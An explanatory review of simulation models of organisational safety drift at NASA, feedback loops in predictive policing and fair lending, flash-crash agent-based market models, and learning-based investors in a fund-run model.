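The shuttle's record shows that a run of successful flights is weak evidence of safety. Shuttles flew 87 missions without losing a crew between the Challenger accident in 1986 and the loss of Columbia. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a loss rate as high as one in 29 flights.

A larger model has nine linked parts, which include the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, safety budgets, and the number and experience of safety staff. Three of its mechanisms matter most for the results:

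- *Schedule pressure.* A backlog of promised flights pushes up the launch rate, which ages the shuttles faster and leaves engineers less time to investigate problems.
- *Standing.* When managers give safety a low priority, the safety organisation loses status. It then attracts weaker recruits and has less power to delay a launch.
- *Learning from incidents.* Staff report more problems if earlier reports led to action. An investigation can end with no action, with a repair of the symptom, with a repair of the underlying cause, or with a rejected proposal that sends the case back. Only repairs of underlying causes reduce risk lastingly, and schedule pressure makes them less common.

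In the standard run, concern for safety briefly overtakes concern for performance after each accident, and risk dips a little before continuing to climb. Leveson and colleagues found that responding to accidents by fixing only underlying causes worked better than fixing some causes and some symptoms. This follows from their assumption of a fixed budget, in which money spent on symptoms can't be spent on causes. They also found that giving more work to contractors hardly changed the risk until NASA had too few experienced people to oversee them, after which the risk rose steeply.

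### The Independent Technical Authority

The accident board had recommended that an independent authority control technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA's version, the Independent Technical Authority (ITA), gave this power to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, whose budgets and managers were separate from the shuttle programme's. NASA asked the MIT team to analyse what could go wrong.

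The team began with four general ways the ITA could fail. It could approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect. The team applied these to each office and its duties and identified 250 specific risks. About three-quarters of them corresponded to variables in the SD model.

An early simulation had suggested that the ITA would reduce risk, but Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that this result came from their assumptions. They had assumed that the ITA would attract highly regarded people, that staff could report problems without fear, and that reviewers would favour fixing underlying causes. It was more informative to ask whether the ITA would keep its influence.

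Dulac and colleagues ran the model 200 times, each for 1,000 simulated months, randomly varying the ITA's input parameters by up to 30% in either direction. The runs split into two groups.

In more than 75% of the simulation runs, the Independent Technical Authority (ITA) quickly reached its greatest influence and then slowly lost some of it. Safety came to look like a solved problem, money moved to more urgent work, and the quality of safety analyses declined. But the ITA's influence then levelled off, and risk stayed low for decades.

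In the other runs, the ITA's influence also rose at first but then collapsed, because the ITA lacked the resources, support or staff to have a sustained effect. As it lost credibility, it could do less about risk, which reduced its credibility further. Accidents became frequent. NASA then spent more on safety analysis, but the warrant holders no longer had the standing to use it. They and the safety staff were overwhelmed with problems and issued many waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

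Under the model's assumptions, the runs show that moderate differences in support can determine whether the ITA's influence lasts or collapses, and that restoring the money after an accident may come too late. The 75% is not NASA's probability of success, because it depends on the 30% range the modellers chose. For example, none of the 200 runs covers a case in which NASA gave the ITA 40% fewer resources than the baseline. The standard error of about 3 percentage points reflects only the random draws. The time scale is not literal, since 1,000 months is 83 years and the shuttles flew for only 30.

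The model also highlighted a weakness in the ITA's design. The warrant holders were independent of the project's budget and schedule, but they relied on help from "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on shuttle projects. These engineers supplied much of the warrant holders' information and lacked the same independence.

### Which warning signs come early enough

Dulac and colleagues used the same runs to look for signs that risk was rising. The number of accumulated waivers, which NASA might seem likely to watch, was a poor indicator because it became noticeable only once risk was already increasing rapidly.

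The number of problems under investigation responded sooner. At first, staff investigate faster when more problems arrive, which is balancing feedback. As the load grows, they cut corners, their repairs work less well and more problems come back. The feedback then becomes reinforcing, as it did when the benefits office hurried. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) describes this number as a promising leading indicator, although in the paper's account it rises at the same time as risk, not before it.

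The number is also ambiguous. It could stay low because nobody tells the warrant holders about problems, so the 2005 analysis recommended checking it against NASA's separate database of problem reports. It could also rise because a successful ITA would encourage staff to report more.

The modellers considered the ITA's ability to recruit the best engineers one of the most promising warning signs. People inside an organisation know which posts carry prestige, so a decline in the quality of applicants, or more departures, could reveal a loss of standing before risk rises much. However, the model assumes that good people apply because the ITA has influence, so the simulation was almost bound to show the quality of applicants falling as that influence declined. Dulac and colleagues acknowledged that all these signs still needed testing on the real organisation.

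Later events at NASA fit the model's account of pressure. Thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed on its way to the International Space Station in June 2024. Investigators found that NASA had at times put its wish for two companies able to carry crews ahead of technical concerns, Aerospace America reported. NASA's safety panel still stresses the need for a strong and independent technical authority, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). Neither report tests the model, because many other explanations of NASA's problems also include pressure from above.

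### Drift towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar process more generally in 1997. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going Solid*, picture an organisation as a point that moves within three boundaries. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have too much work, and beyond the third it has accidents. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the point away from the first two boundaries and therefore towards the third.

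The organisation faces costs and workload every day, but it often finds the accident boundary only by crossing it. Suppose an aircraft part fails if it goes 2,000 flying hours without grease, and nobody knows this. An airline greases it every 500 hours and lengthens the interval by 10% after each year without trouble. The 14th extension brings the interval to about 1,900 hours and the 15th to about 2,090. The part would fail after the 15th extension, yet the case for that extension would look stronger than the case for any earlier one, because the airline would have its longest record without trouble.

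Researchers have since turned Rasmussen's theory into a system dynamics model, and its simulations reproduce the drift. According to Rasmussen, the organisation's idea of acceptable performance also shifts, so it can end up working very close to the real boundary without regarding this as unusual. Reproducing the drift in simulation shows that the theory is internally consistent and that the causes it describes are sufficient to produce drift. Estimating how fast a real organisation drifts requires data.

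### The confidence trap

Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, added a regulator. Their SD model represents an operator, such as an airline, and the agency that oversees it. The model's documentation, *Supplement S1*, gives the equations. The trap develops as follows:

1. The industry learns from everyday failures, and they become rarer.
2. The regulator takes this as a sign that the operator is competent, and trusts it more.
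3. Greater trust leads to closer cooperation. The regulator accepts smaller safety margins, such as delayed preventive maintenance.
4. Meanwhile, the operator trades safety for productivity, and safety standards go out of date because few failures prompt anyone to revise them.
5. A disaster happens when its likelihood exceeds the remaining capacity to prevent it.

The error is in the second step, because everyday failures say little about rare disasters. The third step uses two short equations, with most quantities on a scale from 0 to 1:

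cooperation = 0.5 × trust / 0.8

capacity the operator aims for = 1 − cooperation

Trust starts at 0.1, which gives cooperation of about 0.06 and a target capacity of 0.94. If trust rises to 0.8, cooperation reaches 0.5 and the target capacity drops to 0.5. Actual capacity follows the target with a two-year delay. In the standard run, a whistleblower goes public around month 52, but this has too little effect to prevent the disaster around month 63. Safety then improves sharply and later begins to erode again.

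Changing any one of the 12 most influential parameters by 10% in either direction did not prevent the disaster within ten years. Larger changes had these effects.

| Change to the standard run | Result over ten years |
|---|---|
| Normal level of cooperation cut from 0.5 to 0.3 or less | No disaster |
| Whistleblowers speak up at a safety gap of 0.56 instead of 0.72 | No disaster, six bursts of whistleblowing |
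| Lessons from failures raise industry standards twice as much | No disaster yet, but the likelihood is 0.43 and the capacity 0.45 |
| Safety starts at 1.0 instead of 0.7 | The same drift, only slower |

The whistleblowing result is less encouraging than it looks, because real employees would have to raise the alarm repeatedly over very small declines. The model calculates the safety gap as 1 minus the product of the operator's safety and the industry's standards. Both start at 0.70, so the gap starts at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.56, someone goes public when both have fallen to about 0.66. With the standard threshold of 0.72, both have to fall to about 0.53.

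Bhardwaj and Akkermans also want to find a level of cooperation that is neither too high nor too low. But in their equations, cooperation reduces the capacity to prevent disasters and has no benefit, so less of it is always safer. In reality, a regulator that cooperates too little might not learn about problems, as happened to the ministries in Walkerton.

### Variables without a unit

These models depend on trust, credibility, complacency and safety culture, which have no natural units, unlike the scans and minutes in a queue model. The difference between 0.43 and 0.45 in the table determines whether a simulated disaster happens, but no survey could detect so small a difference in a real industry.

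In the MIT team's 2007 simulations of NASA's plans for new spacecraft, very strict enforcement of the schedule changed the completion time by less than 2% but made the finished spacecraft much less safe. The study measured completion time in months and safety with a score that combines how many of the hazard analyses the designers used, how good those analyses were and how many designs fully met the safety requirements. Dulac and colleagues warn that a spacecraft with twice the score would not necessarily have half as many accidents.

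They reply that users should not concentrate on the numbers. A model can still show which of two policies does better, whether a benefit later turns into harm, and whether a tipping point exists. They quote the engineer Eberhardt Rechtin: "If being absolute is impossible in estimating system risks, then be relative." Leveson and colleagues likewise call their work risk analysis, which studies what drives risk, rather than risk assessment, which would estimate the likelihood of an accident. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2001) makes an even more modest case for simulation, which is that it sets out a mental model for safety experts to discuss.

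This reply is right about some features of a curve. Squaring every risk score would leave the peaks in the same months, keep higher-risk runs ranked above lower-risk ones, and keep the two groups of ITA runs separate. But it would turn a steady climb through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, which looks like acceleration. The steepness of the rise in risk from contracting depends partly on the scale, so that rise is weaker evidence than the split between the ITA runs.

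Even a relative comparison can fail when a score combines several things. For example, a policy might raise the share of hazard analyses in use from 0.5 to 0.8 but lower their quality from 0.8 to 0.6. With equal weights, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.70. If quality counts three times as much, the score drops from 0.725 to 0.65. Dulac and colleagues let users choose other weights, but then two users could rank the same policies differently.

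The modellers had experts on NASA and on safety culture review the parts of the first model. For the ITA study, they cut the feedback loops in each part and tested it separately to see whether it behaved sensibly. For example, the safety budget should stay constant without outside pressure. For the 2007 model, they interviewed 44 NASA employees, revised the model in response and set the size of the workforce from employment records. These checks show that the models match what informed people believe about NASA, but they do not test whether simulated risk rises and falls with real risk. Two lost shuttles would be far too few to test this.

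The confidence trap model is based on even less data. Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose values for its 43 parameters so that the simulation would resemble one case, the Alaska Airlines crash that killed 88 people in 2000. With so many adjustable values, matching one accident doesn't test the model. A better test would be to keep the values fixed and check whether the model also fits other disasters and operators that had no disasters.

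Better measurements might help. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* (2015) suggests using results from safety culture surveys, which US aviation already uses widely, as simulation inputs, but notes that nobody had worked out how to derive such measures from routine data such as absenteeism. Some variables in the NASA models are easier to observe. An organisation can record its number of open investigations, the weeks each one takes, the share that end in fixing the underlying cause, and the years of experience of its safety staff. If those figures did not worsen over a long run of successes, the models' account of complacency would be wrong for that organisation, whatever unit they used for risk.

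## Policing and lending algorithms that shape their own data

Police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed. A low count could mean that there were few crimes or that few were recorded, just as a low number of open investigations at NASA could mean that there were few problems or that few people reported them. If software uses these records to decide where officers go, it also influences which crimes they notice. The next records then partly reflect the earlier predictions, so a prediction can seem correct even if it was wrong.

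Kolt and colleagues use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) gives the example of lending decisions based on predicted default risk, which can alter how borrowers spend and repay. In policing, a prediction can also change recorded crime without changing how much crime occurs. For example, officers may catch more drug users in a district even though the number of people using drugs there stays the same.

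### Drug crime in Oakland

The American company PredPol sold software that predicted which small areas of a city would have the most crime. Its algorithm came from earthquake research. Each recorded crime temporarily raised the predicted crime rate at that place, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders called it race-neutral.

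In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents that matched the city's demographics. They then estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, with more users mainly where more people lived, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city.

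They then ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it selected each square. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

That run contained no feedback, because the simulated patrols found no additional crime. The twofold difference came entirely from the existing records. In another run, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in the targeted squares, and fed the additional crimes back into the algorithm. The gap between the predicted crime rate in those squares and the rate elsewhere then kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption, the run shows that the loop can occur but gives little indication of how large it would be in a real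 city.

Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers reply that they chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. They add that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. The feedback run assumes only that patrols find more crime where they go, so it does not depend on where people use drugs.

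### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a model simple enough for a proof. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. Its colour decides which district the officer patrols, so patrols are proportional to recorded crime.
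2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, add a ball of that district's colour.

Suppose the true crime rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split of the patrols is equally likely, so there is one chance in five that one district ends up with more than 90% of them. Early luck decides the outcome, because each crime found in the first few days changes the proportions much more than later ones do. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 20 black ones, perhaps because of past prejudice, A's share will stay close to 75%. On average, the loop neither worsens nor corrects this bias.

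Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols start out evenly divided, B supplies 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4%. B then receives more than half the patrols, which increases its share of new records further. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually receives nearly all the patrols, however small the difference in crime rates.

If both colours grow at their average rates from ten balls each, B's share reaches 90% only after about 350 billion recorded crimes. If crime were twice as common in B as in A, about 900 would be enough. Real systems move faster because they give less weight to old records or drop them. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% per day. With that rule and enough officers for random variation to average out, the difference between 10% and 11% would give B 90% of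 the patrols in about six and a half years.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's drug-use estimates for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first district, but in the simulation nearly all of them ended up there.

### Correcting for where patrols went

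Their correction discards some records of the crimes that patrols find. When patrols find a crime in one district, the program keeps the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols.

Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and B gets 100. With the true rates above, officers find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The program keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, which leaves 9 and 9.9. Their ratio is 1 to 1.1, which matches the true rates. The method works much like the weights in importance sampling. A police department can apply it without changing the prediction software, because it only filters the input. When Ensign and colleagues used it with PredPol's algorithm, the predictions were noisy but fluctuated around the correct split. The filtering probably adds to the noise, since it discards about four-fifths of the records in this example.

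The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop twice as many people per patrol in A, they may record twice as many offences there even though residents of both districts offend equally often. The program has data on how many patrols went to A but not on how those officers behaved, so it would estimate that A has twice as much crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail without this assumption.

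### Calls from the public

The strongest objection to both models is that police do not depend on patrols for most of this information. A burglary victim can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. According to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), an early tool based on earthquake research used incident calls and calls for service. Lum and Isaac's records also included some crimes that had not led to an arrest.

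Ensign and colleagues extended their model to include such reports. In the extended model, the patrol split settles where each district's share of patrols equals its share of new records. If the public reports crime in proportion to its true rate, their formula gives these results for the two Oakland districts.

| Weight of public reports in the data | Patrols sent to the first district |
|---|---|
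| None | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% (the correct share) |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports do not remove the error completely. But giving reports half the weight reduces it from 43 percentage points to about 3. Even a modest flow of independent information stops the runaway feedback. *FairSense* (2025), which uses simulation to find what most affects fairness over time, also stresses the importance of discovering crime outside the hot spots.

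Crime reports can be biased too. Semsar, Waters and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts whose residents reported fewer crimes received fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had. Unlike the runaway in the urn model, this error grows only if patrols also change people's willingness to call the police. Drug possession often has no victim to make that call, so the objection is weakest for the offence that Lum and Isaac studied.

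### Evidence from real patrols

Neither model allows for patrols preventing crime. If they do, the targeted area produces fewer records, its predicted rate falls and the officers move elsewhere, which is balancing feedback. Cabrera, Cid and Veneri studied a programme in Uruguay that sent more patrols to places with many robberies (*Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, 2026). Police presence there rose by 48%, and robberies fell by 23%.

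*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured the effects of PredPol in a large American jurisdiction. In November 2019, police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software predicted, which changed the areas on officers' maps. The software continued to calculate the old areas without showing them to anyone, so Jabri could compare areas officers had received with similar ones they had not. For every 1,000 areas on the maps, there were about 3 fewer serious property and violent crimes. Officers also appeared to record more traffic incidents, and racial disparities in arrests increased.

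Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. This jurisdiction's predictions used robberies, car thefts and similar crimes, which the patrols reduced, so the feedback on the predictions was probably balancing. Traffic incidents were not an input. If they had been, more patrols could have led to more recorded incidents, and those records to more patrols. Results from hot-spot patrols in Leicestershire, England, suggest a similar contrast. Nottingham Trent University found 33% more recorded drug offences and 4.7% fewer of the other crimes it examined. Neither change was statistically significant, and the increase in drug offences may reflect better detection.

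The loop also requires officers to act on the predictions. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police agencies. The software targeted the areas where the most Black, Latino and poor residents lived. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, the arrest rate in those areas was the same whether or not the software had made a prediction for that day. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or their visits may have led to few arrests, but most departments refused to release the data needed to tell. Either way, these figures show no sign of the additional arrests that would drive a runaway loop.

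*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol with the older practice of mapping hot spots from recent crime. The study used an ABM of Baltimore that replayed real crime records over 300 days. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and in half of the eight scenarios the public also reported 40% of crimes.

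PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios and divided patrols most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. However, its patrols became less equally distributed across neighbourhoods, relative to crime, in all eight. The same happened in six scenarios with maps based on a month of data and in three with maps based on a year or more. A short trial could therefore favour the algorithm even if it would do worse over several years. The racial bias also varied in direction, with PredPol's patrols tending to shift towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards white ones in most scenarios when it used all crime records.

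These results undermine the idea that the loop always grows steadily and always harms the same group. They do not show how large the loop is in Baltimore, because Semsar and colleagues treat police records as a complete list of crimes and assume that patrols prevent none. Their detection rule also limits the loop, because one officer detects 50% of crimes and five detect 97%, so a sixth adds less than 2 percentage points. Officers who actively look for offences might behave quite differently. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, still lists feedback loops among the risks of hot-spot mapping.

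### Borrowers and credit scores as stocks

Lenders face a different gap in their data, because they learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and estimates a group's chance at 60% when it is really 85%. The bank rejects the whole group and never receives the repayments that would reveal its error. If it had overestimated the group's chance and approved the loans, defaults would soon have revealed the error.

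The decisions also affect applicants' later credit scores. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, drew this process as an SD diagram with two stocks, the number of borrowers and their group's average credit score. In words, the diagram looks like this:

people receiving loans → **borrowers** → people paying off loans or defaulting

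payments raise the **average credit score**, and defaults lower it

a higher average score → more people receiving loans

Payments create a reinforcing loop because they raise the score, which leads to more loans and more payments. Defaults counteract this loop when a group is gaining access to credit, since more borrowers also means more defaults, which lower the score. But if defaults already outweigh payments, the score falls and the group receives fewer loans. Martin and colleagues did not run the model. They wanted people affected by such systems to help draw the diagrams, so that developers would not overlook causes those people know from experience.

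Lending can lower a group's average credit score even when most of its borrowers repay and raise their own scores. If a repaid loan adds 10 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 30, the group's average rises only if more than 75% of its borrowers repay. If 70% repay, the average change is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 points.

### A fair rule and a wider gap

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a simulation by Google researchers that follows this process over 100 steps. Two groups apply to one bank, and the second starts with lower credit scores. At each step, the bank sets a minimum score, observes who repays, and adjusts the minimum. Repayments raise a group's average score and defaults lower it.

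The researchers compared a bank that maximises profit with one that also has to satisfy equality of opportunity, a rule requiring it to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. To comply, the bank sometimes lowered the minimum score for the second group. That group received many more loans than under the profit-maximising bank, but it also defaulted more, and the gap in credit scores between the groups widened. Whether the rule helped the second group depends on whether access to loans or the average score matters more. A test on one round of applications would have shown that the rule was fair, but would have missed the widening gap.

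The rule can also be satisfied at every step and still fail over the whole period. Here is an invented example.

| | Creditworthy applicants approved, group 1 | Creditworthy applicants approved, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 68 of 120 (57%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |

The bank treated both groups equally each year, but most of group 1 applied in the strict year and most of group 2 in the generous one.

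Other simulations have produced different results. In *Systemic Fairness* (2023), which includes several lenders, the gap in approvals of creditworthy applicants shrank over time because good borrowers' scores rose and bad borrowers' scores fell, making them easier for lenders to tell apart. Both this and the Google result can be true, because a gap in approvals can shrink while a gap in average scores grows. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fairness rule narrowed the gap in approval rates, but the weaker group's scores barely improved with or without the rule.

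A shrinking gap can even be a sign of harm. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals, or after seeing what happens to their peers. Without a fairness rule, the bank's figures appeared to improve because disadvantaged applicants had dropped out. The bank could not see this in its data, because people who never apply leave no record. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates lending where the bank sees repayment only for approved applicants, and found that existing methods for making decisions fairer failed to address unfairness across the whole population.

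Real credit data cannot easily show which simulation is most accurate. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that the usual datasets are snapshots taken under a single approval rule, so they do not show how applicants would respond to another. Testing a rule that researchers expect to harm a group would be unethical and could break fair-lending law. A lender can still test whether its current predictions influence outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes setting aside a batch of cases for an intervention test that gives a yes-or-no answer, and repeating the test at intervals in case the answer changes. If the answer is yes, past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new rule, but estimating those effects would still require a model of how borrowers respond.

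## Financial markets from the 2010 flash crash to AI investors

In a financial market, a sale can within milliseconds change the price every other trader sees, and many of those traders are programs that react just as fast. Researchers use ABMs to study how such reactions can combine to cause a crash. In most of these models, traders follow simple fixed rules, but some recent experiments use learning algorithms and language models instead.

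### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 5% in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next fifteen. More than a trillion dollars of market value briefly disappeared, according to Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) in *Effects of Limit Order Book Information Level on Market Stability Metrics*.

Regulators concluded that a single large order had triggered the crash, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported. An investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The investor's algorithm set the size of its orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored the price.

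Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb, because it includes contracts that traders are passing among themselves. High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, bought contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

Suppose other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute. If nobody resells the algorithm's contracts, its sales settle at about 990 a minute, or 9% of total volume. If fast traders resell each contract five times within the minute, its sales settle at about 1,960. With more than about ten resales per contract, its sales keep growing, because each contract sold creates enough volume for the algorithm to sell more than one in the next minute.

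Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices and quantities at which traders have offered to buy or sell. A large sale is matched with the highest offers to buy first and then with lower ones, so the price drops further when there are few offers to buy. Shortly before the low point, the sale of just 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by more than 1% in half a second.

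That fall triggered an automatic rule that paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to place new orders. The timing fits, but one crash isn't enough to establish what would have happened without the pause, and nobody can rerun that afternoon because the firms involved keep their algorithms secret. Researchers can test each suspected cause by running a simulation with and without it, provided the simulated traders behave enough like the real ones.

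### Rebuilding the crash from trader types

Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012) built such a simulation in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*. Its traders have "zero intelligence", meaning they follow simple, partly random rules and neither learn nor plan. The types of trader come from a study by Kirilenko and colleagues, who had trading records that identified the participants.

In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) rebuilt the model with a few changes. The table shows the traders in their version, and its last column is derived from the other two.

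| Type of trader | Number | Average time between visits to the market | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders | 6,500 | 2 hours | 1% |
| Fundamental traders, who have their own view of the right price | 2,500 | 1 minute | 35% |
| Opportunistic traders, who react to news | 1,600 | 2 minutes | 11% |
| Market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell | 320 | 20 seconds | 14% |
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 39% |

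The 16 high-frequency traders decide whether to buy or sell by comparing the quantities on offer at the best prices:

probability of buying = quantity buyers want / (quantity buyers want + quantity sellers offer)

If buyers want 300 contracts and sellers offer 100, the probability that a fast trader buys is 75%. Once a large seller has used up most of the buyers' orders, leaving buyers for only 50 contracts and sellers offering 200, it drops to 20%. The fast traders then mostly sell as well, which adds to the imbalance in a reinforcing feedback loop.

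Market makers stop trading when the price moves more than 24 ticks within a minute. A tick is the smallest price change allowed, and 24 ticks equalled about half a percent that day. Fundamental traders stop at 70 ticks, or about 1.5%. Each withdrawal removes buyers and makes the next fall steeper. When the large order ends, the market calms, the fundamental traders find the price too low, and their buying brings it back up.

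A market model should also behave realistically when there is no crash. Over 160 runs, Paulin and colleagues' version reproduced several regularities of real markets. Extreme price changes were much more common than a bell curve would predict, but less so when changes were measured over longer periods. Past changes hardly helped to predict the direction of the next one, but large changes in either direction tended to follow large changes.

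The 2012 model's crash was more gradual than the real one because its traders could place orders only within ten ticks of the best price. Paulin and colleagues relaxed this limit for small traders and got a steeper fall. Neither model's traders remember a shock for long, and Paulin and colleagues acknowledge that their market calms down sooner than the real one did.

They also found that longer gaps between orders of the same size made a crash less likely, so order size alone does not determine whether a crash happens. They took the 9% from the regulators' findings but had no data on the gaps, so they chose an average of 10 seconds, which produced a crash within about two minutes. The crash in their model is therefore partly a result of that choice.

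### How forced selling spreads between funds

In the 2010 flash crash, the fall in prices spread from one futures market to thousands of shares. To study one way this can happen, Paulin and colleagues simulated 50 assets, each with its own traders and order book, and 50 investment funds that held them with borrowed money. A fund trades only when it has lost enough that its lender demands it reduce its debt, and it then sells some of every asset it holds.

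Take a fund with $1 million of its own money that borrows another $3 million and invests all of it. Its leverage, here the ratio of debt to its own money, is 3. After a fall in prices, leverage rises to

new leverage = 3 / (1 − 4 × fall in prices)

If the lender tolerates a 1% rise in leverage, a fall of only 0.25% in the value of the fund's assets forces it to sell. The fund loses $10,000 and must sell $30,000 of assets to bring its leverage back to 3. Each dollar lost forces three dollars of sales, which lower prices for every other fund that holds the same assets.

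In the simulations, higher leverage and larger funds made a cascade of bankruptcies more likely, and more tolerant lenders made it less likely. Crashes hardly spread when lenders tolerated a rise in leverage of more than 3%, which let a fund with leverage of 3 withstand a fall of about 0.7% in the value of its assets. Most cascades bankrupted every fund.

The effect of diversification depended on leverage. At a leverage of 1.5, there were no cascades when each fund held at least three-quarters of the assets, because a crash in one asset cost each fund little. At a leverage of 3, even small losses forced funds to sell, and diversified funds then spread the crash to more assets.

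Overlap between portfolios usually made cascades more likely. The exception was at high leverage, where funds crowded into favourite assets and barely held others, so a crash that began in a barely held asset sometimes did not spread. This benefit disappeared when each fund divided its money equally among its assets.

Paulin and colleagues drew the portfolios at random and had no data on how large a rise in leverage real lenders tolerate. The funds in their model also have no spare cash, so they must sell at once. The results show which conditions help a crash to spread, but the probability of a cascade in a real market would depend on actual portfolios and loan terms, which the model does not include.

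### AI investors who decide whether to leave

The traders in these models follow rules that a modeller wrote. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, instead lets AI systems make the decisions in a standard model of a run on an investment fund.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to withdraw now or wait, and the other 20 always wait. Withdrawing pays 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay:

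payoff from waiting = (50 − 1.25 × withdrawals) / (50 − withdrawals) × 2 × strength

"Strength" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the fund's investments are doing. These are the payoffs at a strength of 0.6.

| Others who withdraw | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor should wait if they expect fewer than 20 others to withdraw, and withdraw if they expect more. Whatever the others do, withdrawing is better at a strength below 0.5 and waiting is better above about 0.76. Between those values, there are two stable outcomes in theory, since either all 30 investors withdraw or all 30 wait. Everyone would be better off if they all waited.

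The first AI investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one estimated the payoffs from waiting and withdrawing at each level of strength. After every round, it moved the estimate for its latest choice a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. After 500,000 rounds, the Q-learners all withdrew below a strength of about 0.56 and all waited above it, which is the best rule for an investor who expects all the others to choose at random with equal probability.

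Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund now paid in full with a probability equal to its strength, and otherwise paid nothing to those who had waited. The average payoff was the same as before, so in theory the Q-learners' behaviour should not have changed. But they now withdrew at strengths up to about 0.85, even though waiting is clearly better above 0.76.

The cause is a learning error called the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. If everyone waits at a strength of 0.8, waiting pays 1.6 on average. But five defaults in a row would reduce an accurate estimate of 1.6 to 0.94 (1.6 × 0.9⁵), which is less than the certain 1 from withdrawing. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is long enough for such a streak to occur. The learner then starts withdrawing and rarely tries waiting again,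 so it seldom gets the payoffs that would correct its estimate. Its withdrawals also make waiting less profitable for the others.

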